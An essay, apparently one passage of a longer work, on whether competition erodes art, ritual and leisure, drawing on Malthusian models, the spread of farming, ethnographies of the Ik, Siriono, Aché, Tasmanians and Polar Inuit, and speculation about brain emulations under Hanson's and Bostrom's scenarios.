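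Wu thinks skill at making luxuries should have improved faster than skill at producing food, because a craftsman can keep a new method secret while a farmer's neighbours soon copy his new crop, and because workshops can divide up their work more finely than farms can. Yet most historians believe that living standards hardly rose before the Industrial Revolution. If so, both kinds of skill must have improved at about the same rate for millennia, while food production grew enormously. Wu says world population rose at least a thousandfold in that time. His own figures, from several million to almost a billion, give a rise of a few hundredfold, but it would still be a remarkable coincidence if the two had kept pace through that much growth.

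Wu's division of goods has some support from England. In the three centuries before 1800, population growth there responded mainly to the price of barley and oats, the food of the poor, which made up only about a tenth of the economy. Cheaper wheat, beef, cotton or candles made little difference to births and deaths. Crops brought to the Old World from the Americas differed from other colonial goods in a similar way. By one estimate that Wu cites, maize accounted for 18 per cent of China's population growth between 1776 and 1910, without any clear effect on economic growth. By another, tea, coffee and sugar had improved English lives by the late eighteenth century as much as a 16 per cent rise in income would have.

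To explain the balance, Wu proposes that selection between groups held luxuries back. In a version of his model with two villages, selection reduces the growth of luxury skills relative to food skills by

S = 0.39·(βδ)^(1/3)·(σ²)^(2/3)

Here δ measures how strongly population responds to food, and σ how much luxury skills vary by chance. Because of the cube root, selection is powerful even when βδ is small. If βδ falls to a thousandth of its former value, S falls only to a tenth. Wu explains that when people respond less to differences between places, the places drift further apart, so each migrant brings a bigger change. Using plausible values, he calculates that luxury skills could improve two and a half times as fast as food skills without raising living standards.

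He also simulated a grid of 100 regions in which people moved slowly towards richer neighbouring regions and carried their skills with them. Without migration, average well-being rose about tenfold in 10,000 years. Migration eliminated this rise, even when only one person in a thousand moved each year to a neighbouring region twice as rich as their own.

### Doubts about the theory

That result depends on the strange assumption that newcomers' methods replace local ones even when they are worse. Wu accepts that this fits conquest better than peaceful migration, so he ran the simulation again with people who copied only better methods. Well-being still levelled off, but only after about 20,000 years. Farming is little more than half that old, so in the peaceful version living standards would have been rising throughout its history. The theory therefore works only if conquest was common or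 newcomers were very bad at learning.

His evidence on migration shows that people moved towards luxury. Between 1600 and 1650, deaths exceeded births in northern European cities by 0.33 per cent of the population a year, but migration from the countryside was so high that the cities still grew by 0.32 per cent a year. In 1881, most of England's industrial counties were gaining migrants and most of its agricultural ones were losing them. But crowding and infection caused many of the urban deaths, and rural migrants were more likely to pick up city tastes than to spread their own. The figures do not show the dilution that the theory requires.

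Invaders ruined both Roman Italy and Song China. Wu cites estimates that income per head had reached about $1,400 a year in Roman Italy and $1,500 in Song China, in 1990 dollars, compared with about $450 in most ancient societies. After the population of the western Roman empire fell, the survivors became poorer, although the Malthusian model predicts that they should have become richer. Even the elite struggled to afford the tiled roofs that ordinary Roman peasants had once had. This fits the two-good model well, because courts, roads and markets had helped craftsmen more than farmers.

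The conquest of China by the Jurchens and Mongols fits the idea of selection by numbers less well, because the conquerors were far fewer than the Chinese and won with horses and organisation. Wu himself says that the Khitans and then the Jurchens adopted luxuries after their conquests, taking up manufacturing and city life, and that this made them easy prey for the next invaders. Levine and Modica similarly think that "barbarian hordes" are good at disrupting societies but leave few durable institutions behind.

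A more basic problem is that Wu defines a luxury as something that benefits individuals at the group's expense, so competition between groups must work against luxuries, whatever happened in history. He admits that this makes the theory a tautology and counts that as a strength, because nobody can refute it. But it is a weakness in a test of value erosion, which needs separate evidence that a custom reduces a group's chances against other groups. The economist Tyler Cowen called an early draft probably the most interesting paper he had read that year, but he was not sure it was sound (*Subsistence economies and surplus economies*, Marginal Revolution, 2013).

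Living standards may not have been flat. *Entertaining Malthus* (Dutta, Levine and colleagues, 2018), which Wu wrote with three other economists, uses a similar model without selection between groups. In the abstract of a working version, reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, they say that lasting improvements are possible even while food stays at subsistence. Wu also cites estimates that income per head doubled in England between 1270 and 1700, though English wages show no such rise before 1600. Alternatively, luxuries may have multiplied but reached few people. DeLong, in *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"*, describes 5,000 years in which elites feasted while the typical person had barely enough. If landlords and kings took most of the luxuries, ordinary people could have stayed poor without any selection against luxury.

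Wu also thinks selection holds back "universal" luxuries, which everyone wants, but not "provincial" ones, such as local art and ritual. Nobody moves to the next valley for its saint or its songs, so these do not attract migrants who would dilute them. He believes this is why poor societies had such varied cultures. But this exemption applies only to selection through migration. A temple that takes a fifth of a group's labour leaves it with fewer farmers and soldiers, whether or not the neighbours care for the temple.

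### The spread of farming

Farming is the best historical candidate for large-scale value erosion. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses it as an example of competition pushing the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farmers got more food from each piece of land, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Foragers had to leave, die or take up farming. No Stone Age people could have organised a worldwide agreement to keep foraging, and Assadi concludes that farming was not really a mistake, since no one decided on it.

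The two-good model shows how such a change could leave people worse off. Suppose farming quadruples food production from the same land and labour. With α = 0.5, the population eventually becomes 16 times as large, so each person has a sixteenth as much land and no more food than before. Pleasures that need land, such as game, furs and room to move away from a quarrel, become scarce. Singing is less affected because it needs little land.

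Skeletons support the claim that health declined. In 1984 the anthropologists Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published a collection of studies from many parts of the world, most of which found more signs of infection and poor nutrition after people took up farming. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the bones and DNA of 167 prehistoric Europeans. Relative to the foragers before them, early farmers were about 4 centimetres shorter than expected from their genes, though the gap shrank when the researchers also adjusted for ancestry. Childhood food and illness affect height, so this suggests that farmers' children were worse fed or ill more often.

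James Wood and colleagues warned in 1992 that skeletons can give a misleading picture of health. A child who dies quickly of an infection leaves an unscarred skeleton, while one who survives for years may have scarred bones, so more scars could mean that more people were surviving illness. This is a serious objection to relying on counts of scars, but it does less to explain why farmers were shorter.

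If farmers were less healthy, they could have spread only by having more children or by winning more land. The demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel found that cemeteries hold a larger share of young people after farming arrives. He took this as a sign of higher birth rates, since a population with many births has many young people to bury. So farming probably increased the population while making individual lives worse, as value erosion predicts.

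Ancient DNA shows that in much of Europe the farmers themselves spread, along with their crops. The first farmers there descended mostly from people in what is now Turkey. Selina Brace and colleagues (2019) found that when farming reached Britain about 6,000 years ago, the newcomers replaced most of the population and mixed little with local foragers. On the continent, forager ancestry became more common in farming villages over the following centuries, so farmers absorbed many of their neighbours. DNA cannot show how the other foragers disappeared, because violence, disease and the loss of hunting grounds would all leave much the same genetic record.

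Wu points out that if foragers had quickly learned to farm, their numbers would have grown as fast as the newcomers', and the newcomers' genes could not have spread so far. Europe is therefore good evidence for selection between groups. But Iosif Lazaridis and colleagues (2016) found that in the region where farming began, the first farmers of the Levant, Iran and Anatolia were genetically distinct peoples, largely descended from local foragers. Crops and techniques must have passed between these peoples without one replacing the others.

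Farming also spread more slowly and less one-sidedly than Assadi's summary suggests. People in the Near East grew cereals for perhaps two or three thousand years before the plants became fully domesticated, while still hunting and gathering. The foragers of northern Australia knew gardeners across the Torres Strait but did not take up gardening. Some peoples also moved away from farming. Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argued in 2012 that people in Britain largely gave up cereals within several centuries of the crops' arrival and relied on livestock and wild foods such as hazelnuts until the Bronze Age. Other archaeologists think cereals remained important in some areas. In North America, the Cheyenne left their farming villages in the eighteenth century to hunt bison on horseback.

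These cases weaken the idea that farming was irresistible. But the horse had made hunters richer and better at war, so the Cheyenne do not show that people could ignore competition. Voluntary adoption does not refute Assadi either. Each family could sensibly choose to plant a little grain to get through the winter, and its grandchildren could find that there were now too many people to live without it, a result nobody had chosen. That account is harder to defend where people could go back to foraging and did.

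### What farmers lost and what they kept

Health is the best-documented loss. The loss of leisure is less certain, since gardeners seem to work no longer than foragers, and only intensive farming, as among the Agta, goes with fewer free hours. Farmers probably lost some autonomy too, because they couldn't get away from a bully without leaving their fields and stored grain behind, whereas a forager can often join another camp. Stores also have to be guarded. Robert Rowthorn and Paul Seabright, cited by Levine and Modica, argue that people became worse off after adopting agriculture because farmers' resources were harder to defend.

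Equality declined more gradually. Timothy Kohler and colleagues (2017) compared house sizes at 63 archaeological sites, on a scale from 0, where all houses are the same size, to near 1, where inequality is extreme. Foragers averaged 0.17, small-scale farmers 0.27 and larger farming societies 0.35. House size is a crude measure of wealth, and it doesn't capture the slaves and hereditary chiefs of some foraging peoples, including those of the north-west coast of North America. But the rise in inequality matches the written record of later farming states, in which a few families owned much of the land.

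Art, ritual and religion did not decline in the same way. At Çatalhöyük, a farming town in Turkey from about 9,000 years ago, people painted their walls and set bulls' horns into their houses. In and around Jericho, early farmers modelled faces in plaster on the skulls of their dead. The farmers who replaced Britain's foragers put a great deal of labour into tombs of earth and stone, and their descendants began Stonehenge.

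If erosion is strong, groups with less art and ceremony should spread at the expense of groups with more. In Britain, the farmers who spread were among the great monument builders of prehistory. Their monuments don't show that they spent a larger share of their time on ceremony than the foragers had, because dances and songs leave no remains, and a large population can build a large tomb with little effort from each person. But farming gave them so much more food that they could devote much of their labour to ceremony and still displace the foragers. In the model, a group whose farming is twice as productive as its rival's can spend half its labour on luxuries and still have twice as many people.

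## Cultures that lost arts, ceremonies or generosity

Early farmers kept their ceremonies while taking over other people's land, but some small societies have lost dances, rituals or the habit of sharing food. Writers have often blamed hunger, and if they are right, these cases are among the best evidence for value erosion among the poor. But hungry people can stop dancing without forgetting how, and a dance can also be lost because too few dancers survive to teach it or because invaders have broken up the groups that performed it. If competition was the cause, those who dropped the custom should have done better than those who kept it.

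### What famine does to sharing

In *Social Responses During Severe Food Shortages and Famine* (Dirks, Armelagos and colleagues, 1980), the anthropologist Robert Dirks compared reports of famines and described three stages, which he named after the body's responses to stress. In the first, alarm, people become restless and more sociable. They share food more widely than usual, and some migrate or riot. In the second, resistance, they save their energy. They visit each other less, hold fewer ceremonies, and share only with close relatives, then only within the household. In the last, exhaustion, households break up and people look for food alone.

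The first stage fits strong erosion poorly, because people give away more food as it becomes scarce. The later stages fit it better, but sharing that works as insurance, like Ju/'hoansi gifts, would also break down once everyone was short of food.

Hunger can also make people withdraw without any change in their culture. At the University of Minnesota in 1944 and 1945, Ancel Keys and his colleagues fed 36 healthy volunteers about half their normal food for six months. The men lost about a quarter of their weight. Many became irritable, avoided company and lost interest in almost everything except food. Most recovered after some months of eating properly.

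Ceremonies sometimes continue through a famine in a smaller form. The anthropologist Raymond Firth was on Tikopia, a small Pacific island, in 1952, after a cyclone had destroyed most of the crops. Households shared less with distant kin, theft became common, and families put off feasts. But people stayed polite to guests and still held a reduced version of the Work of the Gods, their cycle of temple rituals. The rituals ended a few years later, after an epidemic, when the last chiefs who led them became Christians.

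The Irish famine of the 1840s may have done more lasting damage. About a million people died, and at least as many emigrated. A century later, a woman from Rannafast in Donegal told folklore collectors that music, poetry and dancing had stopped during the famine and never returned as they had been. Irish music as a whole survived, so her account may fit only the worst-hit districts. Even there, the effect of hunger is hard to separate from the loss of so many musicians, or from the Catholic clergy's later campaign against rowdy wakes and festivals.

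### The Ik of Uganda

*The Mountain People* (1972), by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, is the most famous account of a people made heartless by hunger. Turnbull did fieldwork among the Ik of north-eastern Uganda between 1964 and 1967, and called them "the loveless people". He described parents abandoning their children, and argued that Ik culture had adapted to scarcity by making everyone selfish. He found this so repellent that he wanted the authorities to round up the Ik in groups of about ten, regardless of kinship, and scatter them across Uganda until the culture disappeared.

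If Turnbull was right, long hardship had removed generosity from a whole culture. Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, accept that he may have seen much selfishness, but attribute it to a famine. Drought in 1965 and 1966 killed several of the children and old people Turnbull knew, and the Ik still remember 1966 as an especially bad year. On this view, he was watching people in Dirks's last stage, too exhausted to cooperate, and mistook their behaviour during a famine for their culture.

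Cathryn Townsend did fieldwork among the Ik in 2016 and returned in the next two years. She saw households share food, water, beer, clothes and money from day to day. The Ik have a saying that it is good to share, and 46 of the 60 people she asked said that earth spirits cause trouble for those who don't. They consider it normal to share more in the dry season, when the fields produce nothing. One man explained that if a family keeps its grain to itself, it will run out anyway, and then nobody will help it.

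Townsend also ran an experiment with 120 adults from 18 villages. Each received 2,000 Ugandan shillings, about a day's wage, and decided how much to give to an anonymous member of the community. The 30 who heard only these instructions gave 23 per cent on average. Another 30 were told that the recipient was in need, 30 first answered questions about the earth spirits, and 30 received both prompts. Those who received both gave significantly more than those who received neither, but neither prompt alone made a clear difference. Across all four groups, people gave about 30 per cent on average.

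Townsend and colleagues conclude that the Ik are not unusual. In 17 earlier studies of other societies, people who heard only the basic instructions gave 35 per cent on average, and the researchers would expect a new society to give between 19 and 52 per cent based on those studies. This is a weak test, because the Ik could have given little more than half the average and still fallen within that range. The Ik most often gave nothing. But the Ju/'hoansi also give little in such games, although they share constantly in everyday life, so Townsend's observations in the villages are better evidence than the game.

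The recovery may have been quick. The linguist Bernd Heine worked among the Ik in early 1983, 17 years after the famine and only two years after another. He found them so unlike Turnbull's description that he sometimes felt he was dealing with a different people. Heine also found serious errors in Turnbull's work, so the Ik may have had less to recover from than the book suggests.

The survivors of the famine and their descendants share food, and they share more when times are hard. If selfishness had been an adaptation that families passed on, the famine should have strengthened it, because the most selfish families would have been the most likely to survive.

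### The Siriono of Bolivia

Allan Holmberg made a similar case about hunger in *Nomads of the Long Bow* (1950). In the early 1940s he had lived with the Siriono, who hunted, gathered and did a little gardening in the forests of eastern Bolivia. He wrote that they quarrelled constantly about food, and that some hid it from relatives or ate at night to avoid sharing. They had few crafts or ornaments and could not make fire, so they carried burning sticks from camp to camp. Holmberg thought the search for food left them little time or energy for anything else, although he also recorded songs, dances and drinking feasts.

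Later writers thought Holmberg had mistaken refugees for people living as their ancestors had. In *1491* (2005), the journalist Charles Mann describes how influenza and smallpox swept through Siriono villages in the 1920s. By his account, the population fell from at least 3,000 to fewer than 150 by Holmberg's time. Cattle ranchers were also taking Siriono land, and soldiers hunted down those who resisted. The anthropologist Allyn Stearman, who worked with the Siriono in the 1980s, also argued that they had lost much of an earlier culture.

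The Siriono language supports the idea of an earlier loss. It belongs to the Tupi family, most of whose speakers lived in settled villages and grew crops. *Cultural Phylogenetics of the Tupi Language Family in Lowland South America* places the family's hunter-gatherers on four separate branches, which means that Tupi groups gave up settled farming several times. The paper's reconstruction also suggests that the first Tupi speakers probably had shamans, canoes and tattoos, which some of their descendants lost.

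A family tree of languages does not show when the Siriono stopped making fire, and they could have stopped centuries before the epidemics. The food quarrels are easier to explain by recent events, because people in hiding can't tend gardens or hunt where they like. Hunger may well have been as severe as Holmberg said, but displacement probably caused much of it, so the Siriono are poor evidence about what ordinary scarcity does to a culture.

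### The Northern Aché of Paraguay

The Northern Aché, another Tupi-speaking people who once lived by hunting and gathering, also had to keep embers alight because they could not make fire. In 2025 the anthropologists Manvir Singh and Kim Hill reported that the Aché did not dance and did not sing to their babies. Many researchers, including Singh, had thought both were universal.

Hill spent more than 120 months in Northern Aché communities between 1977 and 2020, according to UC Davis' *Study Suggests Dance and Lullabies Aren’t Universal Human Behaviors*. He heard men sing alone, mostly about hunting, and women sing about dead relatives. Children sometimes copied these songs. Parents calmed babies with playful speech, smiles and funny faces. As far as Singh and Hill can tell, no anthropologist has seen the Northern Aché dance or heard them sing to an infant. HealthDay's *Researchers Say Dance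 and Lullabies Are Learned, Not Hardwired* (2025) puts their population at about 800. Hill could have missed something rare, but he seems unlikely to have missed lullabies during ten years in a group that small.

The absence of dance among the Northern Aché does not by itself prove a loss, because their ancestors might never have danced. But a photograph in ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025) shows the Southern Aché dancing together and playing flutes. The Northern Aché had also lost shamanism and farming, both common among related peoples. Singh and Hill think dance and lullabies probably disappeared along with these practices, during sharp falls in population.

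They allow for a later date, when the Northern Aché moved to reservations and gave up puberty ceremonies and hunting magic. That move was a disaster. *Microdemographic Determinants of Population Recovery Among the Northern Ache* (Baker, Hill and colleagues, 2015) reports that their population fell from about 560 in 1970 to 369 in 1980, mainly because of infectious diseases. DoBeS, a programme that documents endangered languages, adds that deforestation and attacks by colonists helped force the Aché out of the forest, and that most later became Evangelical Protestants. Either date suggests that population decline or conquest caused the losses. The earlier date seems more likely for dance, since the adults Hill met in 1977 had grown up in the forest and should have remembered any dances from only a few years before.

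Hunger is a poor explanation for the Aché's loss of lullabies and fire-making. Their population was growing fast in the last part of the forest period, and a parent can sing to a baby without losing any food. Competition between families is also a poor explanation, because a family would gain nothing by forgetting lullabies and would lose a good deal by forgetting how to make fire.

*Chapter 13 Demography*, part of a textbook on cultural evolution, explains that small groups can lose customs purely by chance. Suppose an epidemic gives everyone a 34 per cent chance of dying, about the proportion by which the Northern Aché declined in the 1970s. A ritual known to one person then has a 34 per cent chance of dying out. The chance falls to 4 per cent if three people know it, and to about one in 50,000 if ten do. Chance deaths could therefore easily remove a shaman's knowledge, but would be unlikely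 to remove a dance that every adult knew. A group that lost such a dance must have been much smaller at some point, or must have stopped holding dances for long enough that the young did not learn them. Bands may have stopped because they were hiding from raiders and needed to keep quiet, but this is only a guess.

### How small groups can lose skills

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) proposes another way for a small group to lose a skill, even one that many people practise. In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or inventiveness. In a large group, somebody usually does well enough to make up for the other learners' mistakes, and the next generation copies that person. A small group has fewer chances of this, so its average skill may fall.

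The average change in skill in each generation is

Δz = β·ln N − (α − 0.577β)

Here N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how much copies vary. The first term is the distance between the best performer and the average, which grows with group size. The part in brackets is what the average learner loses in copying. Skill improves only if N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577).

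For a difficult skill with α equal to 8β, the group needs about 1,700 learners to keep it from declining. For an easier skill with α equal to 6β, it needs about 230. If the group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800, the difficult skill starts to decline while the easier one continues to improve.

Henrich used the model to explain what happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Some 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived, and he estimates that about 800 of them would have been learning any particular skill. They had about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. At one site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago, and then bone tools disappeared. Fish bones vanish from sites all over the island about 3,800 years ago, and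 when Europeans later offered Tasmanians fish, they refused it. They also wore only loose wallaby skins in a cold climate, although their ancestors had probably sewn warmer clothes with some of the lost bone tools.

Some archaeologists think these were sensible choices, because seals and birds were more worth the effort than fish, and grease kept people warmer than clothing. Henrich replies that foragers in Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, had nets, fishing spears and sewn capes. The fishing itself is also in some doubt, since the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals.

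In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject the whole account. They say that the only things we know the Tasmanians stopped making are bone points, which were easy to make by breaking a long bone and grinding the end. The Tasmanians kept making things that required more skill, including woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and shell necklaces. They also held funeral rituals, and their rich repertoire of songs and dances lasted into the 1830s. Whether or not they lost other tools, this population of a few thousand kept its arts through some ten thousand years of isolation.

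Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people learn only from the best performer. In most small societies children learn mainly from their parents, and if they learn from nobody else, group size makes no difference. Henrich had already considered a mixture of the two. If people copy the best performer a quarter of the time and their parents otherwise, skills in his model change a quarter as fast, but the group still needs the same number of learners to keep improving. However, in this version Henrich optimistically assumes that people learn from their parents without error.

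The wider evidence is against a general rule. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested group size alongside other influences on the complexity of tools or culture, and only two found that size mattered. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) defended the theory in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, and Vaesen and colleagues replied.

The model may apply less well to the arts than to tools. Henrich says it covers knowledge as well as motor skills, wherever people copy the successful and copy imperfectly. But a badly made fishing net lets fish escape, while a lullaby with half its words changed may soothe a baby just as well. A long ritual with a fixed text would be more vulnerable to copying errors.

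Birds provide a simpler example of a shrinking repertoire. Male Albert's lyrebirds learn to imitate other species mainly by listening to neighbouring lyrebirds. *Conserving avian vocal culture* reports that males in small forest patches imitate fewer species than those in large patches, probably because they have fewer tutors.

### The Polar Inuit

A small population probably also contributed to the loss of skills among the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. In the mid-nineteenth century they numbered no more than a few hundred and had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or barbed fish spears. Without these they could not hunt well on open water, and they caught few caribou or fish. According to *The Cultural Niche* (2011), by Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich, an epidemic in the 1820s had killed many of the older people who knew how to make these tools.

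That date seems too late for the loss of kayaks, because the explorer John Ross met the Polar Inuit in 1818 and reported that they had no boats. An earlier epidemic may have killed the boat builders. Or people may have stopped making kayaks during a cold period, when the sea stayed frozen for longer, and had nobody left to teach them when they wanted boats again.

In about 1862, a small party of Inuit from Baffin Island reached the Polar Inuit and taught them to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. The Polar Inuit adopted the tools quickly, so by then they evidently had a use for them but didn't know how to make them. Milder weather may have helped by making kayaks more useful.

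### Forgetting and being outcompeted

| People | What they lost or suspended | Likeliest cause | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ik | Sharing | Famine | Yes |
| Tikopians | Feasts and wider sharing, then temple rituals | Famine, then an epidemic and conversion | The temple rituals did not |
| Siriono | Fire-making, perhaps some arts and crafts | Epidemics and displacement, perhaps much older losses | Unclear |
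| Northern Aché | Dance, lullabies, shamanism, farming, fire-making | Falling numbers, perhaps conquest | Perhaps in part |
| Tasmanians | Bone tools, perhaps fishing and warm clothing | Disputed | Not before Europeans arrived |
| Polar Inuit | Kayaks, bows, fish spears | Small numbers, perhaps a colder climate | Yes, through migrants |

None of these cases shows people who dropped a custom outgrowing neighbours who kept it. Conquest is the closest they come to such competition. Settlers took land from the Aché and the Siriono because they had guns, greater numbers and more resistance to the diseases they carried. But the settlers also had music and festivals, and the Aché would still have lost their forest if they had given up dancing sooner. When farming spread, by contrast, farming itself produced the larger population.

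Competition and forgetting should also remove different things. Competition removes customs that use food or labour without helping the group, so dancing all night before a hunt is at risk, while a quiet lullaby is fairly safe. Forgetting removes whatever is hard to learn or known to only a few people, whether or not it is useful. A people can therefore lose both lullabies and fire-making, even though competition would have favoured keeping at least one of them.

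Competition between groups can destroy an art without selecting against it. A people who lose their land to stronger neighbours become fewer and more scattered, and may then forget customs that had never put them at a disadvantage.

These cases can't rule out slower erosion. Outsiders recorded most of them within the past few centuries, which is too short a time for a small disadvantage to remove a custom. If a custom disappeared this way long ago, the descendants of those who won out would have no reason to remember it.

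Survivors of a famine can usually teach their children their customs, but a forgotten custom can return only if somebody reinvents it or brings it from elsewhere. The Northern Aché would have to learn to dance from other people. Singh and Hill say this may already have happened since Hill's fieldwork ended in 2020, as more Paraguayan missionaries arrived.

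## Whether the record applies to minds that can be copied

The Polar Inuit and the Northern Aché probably lost customs because too few of the people who knew them survived. Emulations would be less likely to lose customs this way because, as Bostrom notes, they could keep backup copies of themselves in several places. Competition would be a greater threat to their culture, though Hanson draws partly on the human past to argue that they could live well despite it.

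Foragers and farmers were poor and still had songs, feasts and friends. Hanson's emulations, or ems, will also be poor, but they will have human minds, so they should have these things too. This follows only if their poverty resembles that of foragers and farmers, if their minds stay human, and if whatever protected culture in the past still works when employers can copy their workers.

### What Hanson expects

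On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, Hanson explained why em wages would fall. Factories could make ems as fast as anyone wanted them, so their numbers would grow until wages fell to near subsistence, where he says human wages have been for most of history. He guesses that the economy would double about once a month, compared with every 15 years today. A typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a human, so it would experience a century in just over five weeks. Employers would prefer the best workers, so most ems would be copies of the few hundred most productive people.

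Hanson expects these ems to keep many human habits, such as saying hello and goodbye and finding reasons to meet face to face at work. He also expects them to be more religious than people in rich countries today. *Rituali e religione* (2016), a blog post that reproduces passages from his book, gives several of his reasons. Poverty should make ems more like farmers, who believed in powerful gods that enforced social norms. Religious people today tend to be healthier and more productive. Faith also often grows stronger with age, and according to *The Age of Em*, most ems would have lived for 50 subjective years or more.

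Caplan disagrees in two 2016 posts on Econlib, an economics website. In one, he calls it silly to discuss the love lives and religion of ems, because employers would choose robot-like people to copy. In the other, he says that income has almost no correlation with conservatism, so poverty would not give ems the values of farmers. The second objection is weaker, because comparing richer and poorer people today may reveal little about the difference between a farming village and a modern city.

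If employers pick 300 people out of ten billion to copy, they choose about one in 33 million. The villagers who paid for fireworks and saints' days were ordinary people, and their tastes are poor evidence about a group selected so narrowly for output.

### The price of an idle hour

Late marriage and disease kept subsistence income well above bare survival in some human societies. Ems would have little such margin, because someone could profit by making another em as soon as pay rose above the cost of running one. Unless something limited copying, the closest human comparison would be a labourer's family in eighteenth-century Delhi or Beijing. The wage records do not show what such families spent on ceremony.

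Ems would also give up more for leisure than foragers, whose firelight stories took almost no time from their other work. An em uses paid computer time whenever it is running, and its owner can pause it when there is no work. Suppose one em works for 12 hours and relaxes for 4, and pays for 16 hours of computing. A rival that did the same work without the leisure could charge 25 per cent less. To compete, the first em would need its rest to make it a third more productive.

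### Display among copies

Much of the art and ceremony in the historical record helped people show their wealth, skill or loyalty. Bostrom suspects that such display explains the "useless" things even Pleistocene people did, but he gives three reasons to doubt that display would protect such habits among uploads.

Many displays in nature attract mates. Uploads would reproduce by copying, so displays such as the grand weddings in Karnataka would lose one of their purposes. This matters less for storytelling, since skilled Agta storytellers seem to have gained more from their neighbours' help than from courtship. *The Age of Em* expects employers to copy whole teams together, so they might well copy a storyteller who kept a team on good terms.

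Direct inspection is a more serious problem. Bostrom points out that lenders already rely on bank statements rather than expensive watches, and he suggests that auditors might one day examine a mind and certify its qualities. Fasting and fire-walking are convincing signs of loyalty because nobody can observe loyalty directly. If an auditor could observe it, a commune would no longer need hard rules to keep out freeloaders. The decline of hxaro is a partial precedent, because the Ju/'hoansi largely gave up their gifts to distant partners after wages and pensions began to serve some of the same purposes.

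He remains unsure whether the surviving displays would have any value of their own. They might have it, like the nightingale's song, or lack it, like the toad's croak. He cites the wealth that potlatch hosts destroyed as pure waste. The American communes support this doubt, since some tested their members with celibacy.

### Four restraints on competition

In his essay about the rats, Alexander also asks why competition has not already destroyed everything else that people value. He lists four restraints: excess resources, physical limits, the usefulness of serving people's wants, and coordination. He doubts that any of them would hold against sufficiently advanced technology.

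Surplus resources gave English labourers their free time after the Black Death, and may have supported much of the art that foragers made between population crashes. These surpluses lasted because human populations recover slowly. If ems (brain emulations) could double their numbers every three days while the economy doubled every 30, their population could grow 1,024-fold in a month while output only doubled, so they would use up any surplus within days.

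Hanson thinks that even much slower copying would end in poverty. In *This is the Dream Time*, he calculates that income doubling every century would grow by a factor of 10^3000 in a million years, while our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. He concludes that only strong central controls could prevent this poverty, though he says our distant descendants will be "basically happy". But the same essay gives a reason to expect less culture among them. Hanson believes that people evolved to spend more on leisure, charity and morals in good times because the friends and reputation they gain will still help them in bad times. If he is right, even fully human minds might cut back on this spending if good times never came.

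Physical limits protected rest because tired people work badly. *Collections* (2025), a series on Devereaux's blog, notes that peasants in warm countries commonly stopped work at midday, and that such a break can help people get more done. Copying could get around fatigue without changing the mind. An employer could copy an em that had just come back from a holiday, set a thousand copies to work, and delete them before they got tired. Every copy would remember the holiday, which the employer would have paid for only once. *The Age of Em* predicts that most ems will be temporary copies that exist only for a short task.

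The need to satisfy workers and customers has protected culture when they could go elsewhere. Medieval employers had to tolerate idle days when labour was scarce, and artisans with their own tools could keep Saint Monday. An em that insisted on a free Monday would have much less power, because its employer could copy one that did not. Alexander expects this protection to fail once machines replace people as workers and leave them without wages to spend as customers. In Hanson's scenario some rich customers would remain, because biological humans would be, as Caplan points out, "fabulously wealthy". They might pay ems to sing, but that singing would be work rather than leisure.

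In medieval Europe, the Church required rest on saints' days across many villages and kingdoms. People who kept a saint's day were protected from falling behind because their rivals were usually resting too. This protection weakened when rulers began to worry that idle days made their countries poorer.

Bostrom sees the same weakness in any local attempt to protect uploads. A state could tax the most ruthlessly efficient minds and subsidise those that still enjoyed life, but it would then produce less than a state that did neither, and competition between states would select against it. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one highest authority and no outside rivals, could control this selection. No past society had such an authority, so we can't tell from history whether it would protect art and leisure or suppress them.

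### Competition is never perfect

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies to Alexander in *Perfect Competition*. He accepts that perfect competition would destroy all value except what it rewards, but argues that competition must be imperfect because much of value remains. Economists' definition of perfect competition requires many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, and full knowledge of the market. If any of these conditions fails, prices need not fall to the cost of production, and producers may have something to spare.

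Mowshowitz adds that old Malthusian traps tended to break down. When people have nothing to spare, they neglect their children, let buildings and roads decay, and stop defending the norms they depend on. Eventually a new threat arrives, the order collapses, and the survivors start again. The quick fall of the Qin dynasty may be an example, although harsh government alone could have brought it down.

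The record is good evidence against the view that the example of the rats applies to every market or village. It is weaker evidence that values are safe, because erosion may still be under way.

The reply also applies less well to ems. Copies of one worker are almost identical products, and new workers can enter the market as fast as computers can run them. Copies also don't need years of care before they can work, so an em society could neglect child-rearing for much longer than a human one. Mowshowitz himself warns that shocks might stop in a more static and technologically advanced future, which would make the danger much greater, but he treats that as a separate problem.

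### How fast selection could work

In the earlier rat calculation, a small sect with a 1 per cent advantage took about 460 generations, roughly the whole history of farming, to become half the population. A custom could therefore have survived among farmers until now even if selection had worked against it the whole time.

Uploads could go through the same 460 rounds in less than four years if each round of copying took three days, in line with Bostrom's estimate. At that rate, the disadvantage of the Mexican towns with badly timed festivals would take about three years to have its full effect, instead of 8,700.

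Once all the computers were full, the pace would depend on how quickly owners replaced one copy with another, and Hanson's account of temporary copies suggests they would do so often. An em that thought a thousand times as fast as a human would experience those four years as nearly four thousand, and so have more time to notice the danger. But employers could select far more sharply than nature does. A farmer whose harvest is 1 per cent better will outgrow his neighbours only slightly, whereas an employer who finds an em that works 1 per cent better could replace all the others with copies of it.

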